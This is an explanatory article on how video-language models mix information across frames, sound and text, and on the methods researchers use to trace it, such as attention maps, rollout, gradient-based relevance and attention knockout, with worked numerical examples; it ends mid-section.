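# How video-language models combine information across time, picture, sound and text, and how attention is used to trace it

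## What happens to a video inside a video-language model?

A video-language model (often called a "Video-LLM") is a language model that also receives video as tokens and answers in text. Each token is a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Pieces of words and patches of a picture both take this form inside the model, so one network can process them together. A user can ask the model what happens in a clip, in what order, or how many objects move, and it produces its reply one piece of a word at a time. Anyone can download the weights of open model families such as LLaVA and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, and most research on the inner workings of video-language models uses open models of about 7 billion parameters.

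Many questions about a video can't be answered from any single frame. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025), for example, uses questions in which the model must choose between "wear jacket" and "take off jacket". Individual frames of the two actions can look much alike, and only their order separates them. Before it produces the first word of its answer, the model has to combine information from different frames, and combine that with the words of the question. Following one such clip through one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, shows where this can happen.

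### From a clip to a row of tokens

The model receives only a sample of the video's frames. *Tango* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of video tokens, uses 32 frames per video for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In a one-minute clip, neighbouring frames are then nearly two seconds apart, and the model receives no frame of a movement that begins and ends between them. Other developers sample at a fixed rate. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) took two frames per second and lowered their resolution where necessary to keep a video within 16,384 tokens.

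Each frame then goes to a vision encoder, a network that divides the picture into a grid of square patches and produces one vector per patch. A projector, usually a small two-layer network, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's input vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision, the encoder produces 729 vectors per frame, in a 27 by 27 grid, and a pooling step merges neighbouring vectors to leave 196 video tokens, as *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) describes. Each token corresponds to a small block of patches, but because the patches of a frame exchange information inside the encoder, a token for the sleeve of the jacket also carries some information about the rest of the picture.

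In this design, the token so far contains information from only its own frame. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, write the step as F_i = Proj(Enc(x_i)), where x_i is frame i and no other frame enters the formula. The tokens from all frames then form a single sequence in frame order, followed by the question tokens, which include any answer options. A short instruction often comes before the video tokens.

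### What a layer does with the row

The row of tokens passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a token carry information from the first layer to the last almost unchanged. Attention is the only part of such a layer that can move information from frame 3 to frame 20, or to a word of the question, so researchers studying how a model combines frames begin with it.

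The computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's vector by a different matrix of learned weights. The layer compares each token's query with every token's key to score how well they match, and the value is the content that a token passes on. Q, K and V stack these vectors for the whole row of tokens, so QKᵀ holds the scores for every pair. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the average of the values, weighted by those numbers.

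M, the causal mask, adds 0 to a token's score with itself or with any token earlier in the row, and −∞ to its score with any later token. Suppose a token has a score of 2 with an earlier token, 0 with itself and 5 with a later token. Without the mask, the later token would get most of the weight. The mask reduces that weight to exactly zero, leaving 0.88 for the earlier token and 0.12 for the token itself.

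Each layer runs this computation several times in parallel, and each run is called an attention head. Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents each token as 3,584 numbers, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, so a layer has 28 heads (groups of seven share their keys and values). With 28 layers, one pass through the model produces 784 tables of attention weights.

Because of the mask, the last frame's tokens can draw on everything before them, but the first frame's tokens are the same whatever happens later in the clip. The question comes after the video, so no video token can attend to it. The model therefore represents the jacket clip the same way whether the user asks about the jacket or the wallpaper, and what matters for the question can only be selected in the text tokens.

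After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token in the row into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It uses these probabilities to choose the first word of its answer, or the letter of an answer option. Any information from the frames that affects this choice must have reached the last token by the end of the final layer, directly or through other tokens.

### Position in the row, in time and in space

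Without the mask or a positional encoding, attention would ignore the order of tokens, because the score of a query and a key would depend only on their content. A positional encoding adds information about where each token is. Current models mostly use rotary encoding, which *VideoRoPE* (2025) describes as a rotation built from sines and cosines of different frequencies. The model groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m is rotated by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, their dot product depends on the difference (m − n)θ, and therefore on the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different rates, with the faster ones capturing small distances and the slower ones large distances.

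A single running number suits text better than video. The same spot in two neighbouring frames of the jacket clip is 196 places apart in the token sequence. Wang and colleagues therefore split the rotary encoding of Qwen2-VL into three axes. Some of the pairs rotate according to time t, others according to height h, and the rest according to width w. A token in the third frame, fifth row and ninth column gets the position (3, 5, 9), and its counterpart in the next frame gets (4, 5, 9). For a text token at position m, all three numbers equal m, and the scheme reduces to ordinary rotary encoding, as the formula in *VRoPE* (2025) shows.

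The developers of the Qwen models have since revised the time axis twice. In Qwen2-VL it advanced by one per frame, however many seconds separated the frames. Qwen2.5-VL tied it to elapsed time. In long videos this produced very large and widely spaced numbers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so Qwen3-VL writes the time into the row as text, for example "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. LLaVA-OneVision has no special encoding for video, as *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) notes, but it still answers questions about order. It is therefore unclear how much models rely on these signals to put frames in order.

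### The two places where frames can mix

Frames can exchange information inside the encoder, which is the older approach, or inside the language model. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) presented TimeSformer, a network that assigned a video to an action category and produced no text. Its simplest form of mixing, joint attention, compares every patch with every patch of every frame. With N patches per frame and F frames, that takes NF + 1 comparisons per patch, including one for a special token that collects the result. The paper's alternative, divided space-time attention, has two steps in each block. A patch first attends to the patches at the same place in the other frames, and then, with the updated vectors, to the patches of its own frame. This takes N + F + 2 comparisons per patch. For 8 frames of 196 patches, joint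 attention takes 1,569 comparisons per patch and divided attention takes 206.

The divided version was also slightly more accurate, scoring 59.5% against 58.5% for joint attention on Something-Something-V2, a collection of short clips, and 78.0% against 77.4% on Kinetics-400. Part of this difference may come from size, since the divided version had 121.4 million parameters and the joint version 85.9 million, and Bertasius and colleagues point to the larger capacity. When they removed attention across frames, accuracy fell to 36.6% on Something-Something-V2 but only to 76.9% on Kinetics-400. A network can evidently recognize most of the Kinetics actions without relating one frame to another, so a good score on a set of videos is weak evidence that a network combines frames.

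*VidLA* (Rizve, Fei and colleagues, 2024), a later encoder of this family, kept the step in which a patch attends to its own place in other frames, and added tokens that summarize the video at several time scales. However, the video-language models that researchers have traced most use a still-image encoder, which processes each frame separately. The language model therefore does all the mixing across time, and its mask lets information pass only from earlier frames to later ones, whereas attention in TimeSformer works in both directions.

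Several widely used models fall between these two designs. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL merge every two consecutive frames at the entrance to the encoder. When Shi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL 8 frames, the language model received 4 merged pairs, so an experiment that traces attention between "frames" in that model is tracing attention between pairs of frames. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) goes further by letting sampled frames attend to one another in the encoder, forwards and backwards, in groups of four, so some information is combined across frames before it reaches the language model.

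Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate depths of the encoder and adds them to the video tokens in the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. Swapping only the video tokens at the language model's input therefore leaves these added features unchanged. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) traced a leftover effect of about 1.5 percentage points to them.

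### Where sound enters

An audio-visual model is a video-language model that also receives the sound track as tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a separate audio encoder turns each 40 milliseconds of sound into one token, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The model splits the timeline into two-second chunks. Within each chunk, the video tokens come first, followed by about 50 sound tokens. One step on the time axis of the positional encoding equals 40 milliseconds for both video and sound, so a sound and its frame have matching times. The newer Qwen3.5-Omni also interleaves video and sound, but it uses one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound and adds written timestamps to the token sequence, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

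This order matters because of the causal mask. The representation of a door's sound can include information from the picture of the door in the same two seconds, but only frames in later chunks can use information from that sound. In a design such as *OmniEncoder* (2026), sound and frames share one encoder, so they first interact before the language model.

### Three kinds of attention

Gou and colleagues divide the attention that involves the video into three kinds. Within-frame attention links a video token to tokens in the same frame. Cross-frame attention, or temporal attention, links it to tokens in earlier frames. In text-to-video attention, a question token attends to video tokens, and information moves from the video to the text.

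The three differ greatly in number. The jacket clip has 32 × 196 = 6,272 video tokens, and the table below shows how many pairs a layer scores under the causal mask. The text row assumes 100 text tokens, which is high for the questions Gou and colleagues used.

| Kind of attention | Calculation | Pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Within a frame | 32 × (196 × 197 / 2) | 617,792 |
| Across frames | (32 × 31 / 2) × 196² | 19,054,336 |
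| From text to video | 100 × 6,272 | 627,200 |

There are about 19 million token pairs across frames and about 0.6 million within them, a ratio of about 31. For F frames of n tokens each, the ratio is (F − 1) × n / (n + 1), which is close to F − 1. It is about 7 for the 8 frames of 144 tokens that Kim and colleagues used. These counts include all possible links and don't show which ones carry useful information, but they affect how attention weights should be read. If the final video token spread its weight evenly over everything before it, 97% would fall on earlier frames. The share would be only 50% for the final token of the second frame. A high total weight on earlier frames is therefore not evidence of temporal reasoning by itself.

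The count also assumes that every layer has attention weights, which is not true of some recent models. In Qwen3.5, only one layer in four is an attention layer (8 of 32 in the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters), according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which process the tokens from left to right and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. These layers have no table of weights between pairs of tokens, so there is no attention map to draw. For this reason, *Look at Where You Think* (2026), a study of Qwen3.5-4B on still images, examines only the 128 heads of the attention layers. Researchers can still intervene on the Gated DeltaNet layers. *Just MLPs* (2026) blocked visual information from entering the fixed-size state in some runs and stopped text tokens from attending to visual tokens in others, and found that the dependence on visual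 information varied strongly from layer to layer.

Researchers can study any of these links by observing attention or by intervening in the computation. Observing attention means recording the weights during an ordinary run, usually as an attention map, a picture of how much weight one token gives to each patch of each frame. In one of Kim and colleagues' maps, the word "begins" in the question gives its weight to a blue sphere at the start of the clip. This suggests that the link mattered, but the answer may not have depended on it. A large weight on a value close to zero contributes very little, and later layers may not use what arrives. Intervening means changing the computation and seeing what happens to the answer. In attention knockout, researchers set chosen entries of the mask M to −∞, run the model again on the same clip and question, and compare the probability of the original answer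 before and after. If the probability drops, the model was using those links in that run. If it does not, the links may have been unused, or the same information may have reached the last token by another route.

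## How is attention over space and time turned into a picture?

An attention map starts from one row of one attention table. Suppose a researcher wants to see which parts of the jacket clip the last token draws on in layer 15 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In each head, that token's row holds a weight for every token before it, including the 6,272 video tokens. The researcher drops the weights on text, splits the rest into 32 runs of 196, one for each frame, and arranges each run in a 14 by 14 grid. The researcher then enlarges each grid and lays it over its frame in colour to make a heat map.

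The picture depends on which token the researcher starts from. A map for the last token covers the information that flows directly into the first word of the answer, while a map for the word "jacket" covers the information that flows into that word. A map for a video token would look the same whatever the user asked.

To get a timeline, the researcher adds up the weights within each frame. If a(f, p) is the weight on patch p of frame f, the height of the curve at frame f is

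T(f) = Σₚ a(f, p)

Summing the attention weights in each frame discards their location within the frame. Two frames can both total 0.05, one from a single patch on the sleeve and the other from small weights spread across the wallpaper, so a timeline is best read alongside the heat maps.

### Averaging over heads and layers

A model with 28 layers of 28 heads produces 784 such rows for the last token alone, and researchers usually average them. Averaging can hide a head that does something specific. Suppose one head in a layer puts 0.9 of its weight on frame 5, and the other 27 spread theirs evenly over the 32 frames. The average weight is then 0.062 on frame 5 and 0.030 on every other frame. Frame 5 gets only about twice the weight of any other frame in the average, although the first head gave it about 280 times as much. An average with two peaks is also ambiguous, since one head may attend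 to both moments or two heads may attend to one each.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) objects to the plain average for a related reason. Heads differ in how much they matter to the output, so weighting them equally distorts the map.

Averaging over layers has a different problem, which is that a token's contents change from layer to layer. In the first layer, a weight on a token from frame 20 is a weight on frame 20. By layer 15, that token may hold a good deal of information from frame 3, but a heat map still shows the weight on frame 20. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) also found that the weights above the third layer of a six-layer text model were almost uniform, so a picture of them had no readable pattern.

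### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's answer was attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the input. For each layer, they average the attention table W over the heads and mix it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

A = (W + I) / 2

They then multiply these matrices from the first layer upwards. The last token's row in the product assigns a share to every input token.

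A sequence of three tokens can show how this works: one patch from frame 1, one patch from frame 2, and the last token. The patch from frame 1 can attend only to itself, so its row of attention weights, in that order, is always (1, 0, 0). The table gives the other rows needed, with invented weights in the same order.

| Row | Attention weights W | (W + I) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, patch from frame 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
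| Layer 1, last token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, last token | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

Three routes lead from the last token after layer 2 back to frame 1. The direct link in layer 2 contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The route through the patch from frame 2, which already contained information from frame 1, contributes 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The route through the last token itself, which attended to frame 1 in layer 1, contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The total for frame 1 is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.27 for frame 2 and 0.48 for the last token itself. Summing over routes is the same as multiplying a row by a column, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for another three-token case.

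A heat map of layer 2 alone would show frame 2 seven times as bright as frame 1. With rollout, the two frames are nearly equal in brightness, because more than half of frame 1's share comes through frame 2.

To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a blank symbol and ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the final layer, raw attention scored 0.29 and rollout 0.71, but raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69. In DistilBERT, a larger text model that they tested against gradients instead of blanks, rollout scored only 0.13 and raw attention 0.09. *Transformer Interpretability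 Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) notes that these comparisons tested rollout only against raw attention.

Rollout also makes the strong assumption that tokens combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states. The method leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks, and it gives the residual connection a fixed share of one half in every layer, whatever its actual share.

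For video-language models, the causal mask is a more serious problem. Abnar and Zuidema worked without a mask and warn that with one, rollout favours tokens early in the input. In the three-token example, if every token spreads its weight evenly over everything it may attend to, the model has no preference for any frame. Yet after two layers, the last token's rollout gives 0.32 to frame 1 and 0.24 to frame 2. After 28 layers, 99.9% of it falls on frame 1, because weight that reaches the first token can never leave. A rollout map that highlights the opening frame may therefore reflect only the mask. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a model with a causal mask.

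The same paper proposes an alternative, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass from a token back to each input. It correlated about as well as rollout in the final layer (0.70). However, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is about 1.5 quadrillion for the jacket clip's 6,272 video tokens.

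### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on which answer a researcher wants explained. For the jacket clip, the map for "wear jacket" would be identical to the map for "take off jacket". The method of Chefer and colleagues separates them with gradients. The gradient of an attention weight is the rate at which the score of a chosen output changes when that weight changes slightly. In each layer they compute

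Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where A is now the raw attention table of one head, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the wallpaper with a gradient of 0.01, 0.1 on the sleeve with a gradient of 0.5, and 0.3 on the door with a gradient of −0.2. The products are 0.006, 0.05 and −0.06. After the negative one is set to zero, the sleeve dominates although it had the smallest weight.

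To carry relevance through the layers, the method starts with R = I and updates it at each layer by R ← R + ĀR. This rule is enough for a model that processes all tokens in a single sequence, but models with separate text and image streams need more rules. The last token's row of R then gives a score for every video token, and these scores are reshaped into heat maps as before.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on networks for still images. They removed patches step by step from the images given to ViT, an image classifier, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when its brightest patches are removed first and slowly when its faintest are removed first. The table gives the results for the class the network predicted.

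| Method | Brightest removed first (lower is better) | Faintest removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM on the last layer's attention | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Earlier method of the same team | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Using gradients doesn't guarantee a better map. Grad-CAM, which also uses them but covers only one layer, did worst in both columns. The 2021 method performs about as well as the team's earlier one, which needs a special implementation of every layer in the network. On LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, accuracy held up well even after the team removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with those faintest on the map. Accuracy stayed above zero even without the image, because the model could still get some answers right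 from the question alone.

Computing gradients for video takes a lot of memory. A sequence of 6,372 tokens gives about 40.6 million entries per attention table, and keeping 784 tables for the backward pass takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. The method also discards negative evidence, so a map for "wear jacket" leaves out the patches that counted against it.

### What maps of video have shown

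The first maps over space and time came from models that did not produce text. Bertasius and colleagues applied rollout to TimeSformer, starting from the classification token. On clips from Something-Something-V2, the maps were brightest on the hand when it was visible and on the object alone when it was not. TimeSformer has no causal mask, so the bias towards early tokens does not arise. However, Bertasius and colleagues showed only a handful of maps and did not score them.

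*TubeDETR* (Yang, Miech and colleagues, 2022) takes a sentence and draws a box around the object it describes in every frame where the described event takes place. Its decoder keeps one vector per frame, called a time query. Each time query attends to the other time queries, to the patches of its own frame, and to the words of the sentence. Each of these three kinds of attention can be drawn as a separate picture.

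For a sentence about an adult who grabs a sports ball, the map over space was brightest on people receiving the ball or gesturing. In the map over words, "adult" and "grabs" had the most weight overall, while the weights on "sports" and "ball" rose and fell during the clip. The map over time linked frames far apart. All three maps are averages over 8 heads and 6 layers. Yang and colleagues divided the weights at each moment by the largest weight at that moment, which makes each moment readable but also makes a moment with weak attention everywhere look as bright as one with strong attention.

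The map over time needs particular caution because training shaped it directly. One term in TubeDETR's training loss pushed down the attention weights of time queries outside the correct start and end, so the weight between them partly reflects what the developers rewarded. Removing a component gives better evidence of what it contributes. When Yang and colleagues removed attention between time queries, the average overlap between the predicted and true time spans fell from 45.9% to 41.7%. When they kept that attention but removed the encoding of time, the overlap fell to 25.2%.

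The clearest maps for a video-language model that answers in text come from Kim and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B further on video and mapped attention from single words in the question to the video. In one clip, the map for "begins" highlighted a blue sphere at the start, while the map for "ends" highlighted the sphere and a green square at the end. In other clips, the maps for "down", "first", "from" and "left" also highlighted fitting moments, such as the frames around a scene change for "from".

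Kim and colleagues then blocked attention between frames and drew the maps again. The words "begins" and "ends" now attended to video tokens close to the question in the input sequence, whatever those tokens contained. In the other clips, the maps for different frames became hard to tell apart.

Because of the causal mask, the tokens of frame 1 never had access to later frames, so blocking links between frames leaves them unchanged. If "begins" stops attending to them, something else must have changed, perhaps the tokens of the later frames, which compete for the same attention weight, or the word's own vector, which already contained information from those frames through earlier layers. Either way, the positional encoding was still in place and was not enough on its own to direct the word's attention to the start of the clip. The blocked model may also be in a state that never occurred in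 training, where its attention maps mean little. And since these are selected examples that a person judged by eye, we can't use them to estimate how often "begins" attends to the right moment.

### Sinks, nearness and token counts

A bright spot can appear for reasons unrelated to the clip's content. One reason is that the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. Trained language models often put this spare weight on a few tokens that contribute almost nothing, called attention sinks, and commonly on the first token of the input. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on the sleeve, whose value vector has length 4. The sink has 14 times the weight, but it contributes a vector of length 0.07, while the sleeve contributes one of length 0.2.

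If the sink is a text token, a map of the video omits it, and rescaling the colours hides how little weight the video received. If the sink is a video token, the map shows a bright patch on something irrelevant, such as a blank wall. To check for sinks, a researcher can multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, or draw the map for several unrelated questions and distrust any bright spot that stays in the same place. Rollout does not correct for sinks, because it ignores the value vectors and counts a sink's weight in full at every layer.

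Bright spots can also appear because tokens are close together in the sequence. The rotary encoding makes a token's scores depend on distance, and the blocked maps of Kim and colleagues show the pattern that remains when little else guides the weights. A single map that favours the last frames is therefore weak evidence that those frames matter. Comparing the maps of two words in the same question is more informative. For example, "begins" and "ends" are at similar distances from the video and share most of this bias, so distance is unlikely to explain a difference between their maps.

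When a researcher adds up attention weights, the totals depend on the number of tokens. If a method for shortening the input leaves 196 tokens in one frame and 49 in the next, evenly spread attention makes the first frame four times as high on the timeline. Comparisons between video, sound and text are distorted in the same way. With 6,272 video tokens and 100 text tokens, an even spread puts 98% of the weight on the video. In a two-second chunk with 400 video tokens and 50 sound tokens, it gives the picture eight times the weight of the sound. Dividing each total by the share it would get under an even spread corrects for this. Taking the mean per token has the same effect, but it makes a frame with one decisive patch among 196 look unimportant.

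### Does a high weight explain the answer?

Even a map free of these distortions shows only how the attention weights are distributed. In 2019, researchers working on text models disputed whether such weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the word was left out. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They argued that when this happens, neither set can be taken as the reason for the prediction.

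Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights one input at a time and left the rest of the network fixed, although the two had been trained together. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different weights, the alternatives were harder to find. These weights also guided a simpler model less well than the original ones did, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the task. On some datasets, though, a network with uniform weights did about as well as the normal one, so a map of the weights can explain little there. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or the only faithful one. A year later, Abnar and Zuidema similarly wrote that it is wrong to equate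 attention with explanation but that attention can offer plausible interpretations.

Jain and Wallace's argument is stronger for video because neighbouring frames are so alike. If one entry of the value vector is 1.00 for the sleeve in frame 12 and 0.98 in frame 13, moving a weight of 0.3 from one frame to the other changes the output by 0.006. This would move the peak on the timeline without changing the model's answer.

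An attention map can highlight the right evidence even when the model doesn't use it, as a later experiment with text models shows. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes an attention head whose weights indicate where in a passage the answer comes from. The researchers changed the answer in the passage and looked at cases in which the model ignored the change and answered from memory. The head still put high weight on the changed words. A video-language model with a static bias could behave the same way, with a heat map that highlights the right frames while the answer comes from common knowledge.

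### Removing what the map highlights

Researchers usually measure whether a map is faithful by removing what it highlights. In a deletion test, they blank out the brightest regions first and track the probability the model assigns to its original response. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the brightest regions first. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

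Such tests are needed because a map that looks right to a person may not be faithful. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for image-language models, raises this problem with scores that compare maps with human attention. When a model hallucinates, a faithful map should highlight whatever misled it, but a person would mark that map as wrong. So far, the maps for "begins" and "ends" have only been shown to look right to people.

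The direct comparisons with attention maps come from still images. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compared its method with six others, including raw attention and rollout, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Its method did about as well as the best of them or better. On captioned photographs, its deletion score was 5.46% lower than the runner-up's with 5% of the pixels removed, and 2.57% lower with 30% removed. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports larger gains over two other methods, 12.7% for insertion and 11.9% for deletion, when LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions. The gains were generally smaller in question answering. The paper attributes this to answers that depend more on reasoning and language habits than on the picture, and a map of the picture cannot account for those influences.

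The tests also have weaknesses. A heavily masked picture is unlike anything in the model's training data, so *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses small masks. It also keeps the original response fixed, so the test measures support for those words but can't show what the model would have written instead. A map's form can also affect its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of text models, found that dense maps are at a disadvantage because a little noise can reorder their many similar values. This argument partly defends the paper's own method, which produces dense maps, but it would apply equally to attention averaged over hundreds of heads.

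These tests are harder to apply to video. If a researcher deletes the sleeve from frame 12 of the jacket clip, nearly the same sleeve remains in frames 11 and 13, so the answer may hardly change even if the model depends on the sleeve. Deleting it from every frame avoids this problem, but then the test gives no information about timing. A more basic limit is that deleting pixels doesn't change the order of the frames. Testing whether the model used that order requires interfering with the links between frames, as attention knockout does.

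## How can one test whether the model used a link between frames?

For an attention knockout, a researcher picks a set of source tokens and a set of target tokens, and stops the targets from attending to the sources. In the mask M of the attention formula, row i and column j hold the entry for token i attending to token j. The researcher sets

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ for every target i and every source j

and leaves all other entries alone. Cutting the links from frame 3 to frame 20 of the jacket clip changes 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries per layer, and cutting all links between frames changes about 19 million.

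Neither cut isolates the frames completely. After the first, information from frame 3 can still reach frame 20 through frame 10. After the second, a question token can still attend to both frames and combine their information. If the answer stays the same without any cross-frame attention, the model may still have compared the frames, but in the text tokens.

A knockout also changes the links it leaves in place, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes this effect in its own knockouts. Suppose a token's attention weights on four earlier tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Cutting the first link leaves a total of 0.6, so the other weights are divided by 0.6 and become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

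Let a be the weight of the cut link, v its value vector, and r the average of the other values under their new weights. Cutting the link changes the head's output from av + (1 − a)r to r, a difference of a(r − v). If the other links lead to neighbouring frames with nearly the same values, r − v is small, so cutting even a link with a large weight changes little. Cutting an attention sink, however, can change the output a lot although the model loses no information. A sink with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing to the output, but removing it makes every other weight ten times larger.

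A knockout can show whether a model uses a link when an attention map can't. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the last token's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31 and stays high through the final layer. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, traced the rise to a few sinks, generally at the first position of a frame. When they stopped all text tokens from attending to video and sound in layers 31 to 35, accuracy on a set of four-option questions went from 42.24% to 42.52%, so the high weights had no measurable effect on accuracy.

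### Why one layer is not enough

Cutting links in a single layer usually changes little. If a researcher blocks frame 20 from attending to frame 3 in layer 10 only, the tokens of frame 20 may already have collected the relevant information in layers 1 to 9, and the residual connection carries it through layer 10. Frame 3's vectors also continue to layer 11, where frame 20 can attend to them again. Kim and colleagues compared blocking links across windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers. Blocking one layer lowered the answer's probability only slightly at any depth, while the wider windows all produced large drops.

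Researchers therefore block several neighbouring layers at once, slide this window through the model and plot the effect at each position. Kim and colleagues used 9 of 32 layers, a width they adopted from earlier work on text models. Shi and colleagues used 5 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Gou and colleagues used 4. A wider window is harder to bypass but locates the effect less precisely. Kim and colleagues label each window by its middle layer, while Gou and colleagues label it by its last, so an effect "at layer 10" refers to layers 6 to 14 in the first study and 7 to 10 in the second.

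Knocking out a link in a window of layers, even a wide one, can miss its effect if the model can also use the link in other layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore compares window knockouts with a knockout in all layers. If the full knockout greatly reduces performance but each window knockout has little effect, the route is probably spread across many layers. A large drop from one narrow window suggests a bottleneck there. Kim and colleagues also extended the knockout one layer at a time, from the first layer upwards and then from the last layer downwards, to check whether information was passing through layers outside their windows. Accuracy fell substantially only when the knockout reached the early-to-middle layers already identified by the window knockouts.

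### How to score the change

Kim and colleagues report the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer, (p_after − p_before) / p_before. Shi and colleagues report the difference in the probability of the correct answer, p_after − p_before. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is −25% on the first score and −20 percentage points on the second. Gou and colleagues use accuracy, sometimes as a share of the unblocked model's accuracy and sometimes in percentage points.

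These scores can rank the same knockouts differently. The table assumes a question with two options whose probabilities sum to one.

| Before | After | Relative change | Difference | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −25% | −20 points | No |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | −44% | −43 points | No |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | −8% | −4 points | Yes |

Accuracy changes only in the last row, where the probability moved least. The weakness of relative change is that it gives small probabilities a lot of influence. A fall from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.40.

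Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a knockout breaks 6 of those answers and repairs 6 wrong ones, accuracy stays at 60%. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how extra images distract an image-language model, reports both the share of spoiled answers that each knockout repairs and the share of correct answers that it breaks, with 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples of the questions. Repairs also happen in video models. Gou and colleagues found that the accuracy of one model, LongVA, rose on a set of first-person videos when they blocked certain layers.

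A drop in accuracy after a knockout is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy falls when the model cannot use the video at all. When Gou and colleagues blocked all attention from text to video, LongVA kept 70% of its original accuracy on one benchmark, and LLaVA-Video kept 48% on a different one. Access to the video therefore accounted for 30% of LongVA's original accuracy and 52% of LLaVA-Video's. A knockout that lowers accuracy by 15% of its original value would remove half of the video's contribution for LongVA but less than a third for LLaVA-Video.

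Longer answers need another step because they have no single option letter to track. Kim and colleagues first let the model write its answer and picked out the verbs. For each verb, they then gave the model the part of the answer that came before it, such as "A boy", and measured how much a knockout lowered the probability of the verb, here "swings".

### Replacing video tokens

A researcher can also remove the information a link would carry, instead of cutting the link itself. In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the video tokens that covered the object in question with an average token, computed from the tokens of 10,000 ordinary photographs. An average token resembles real input more closely than a row of zeros does. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen tokens.

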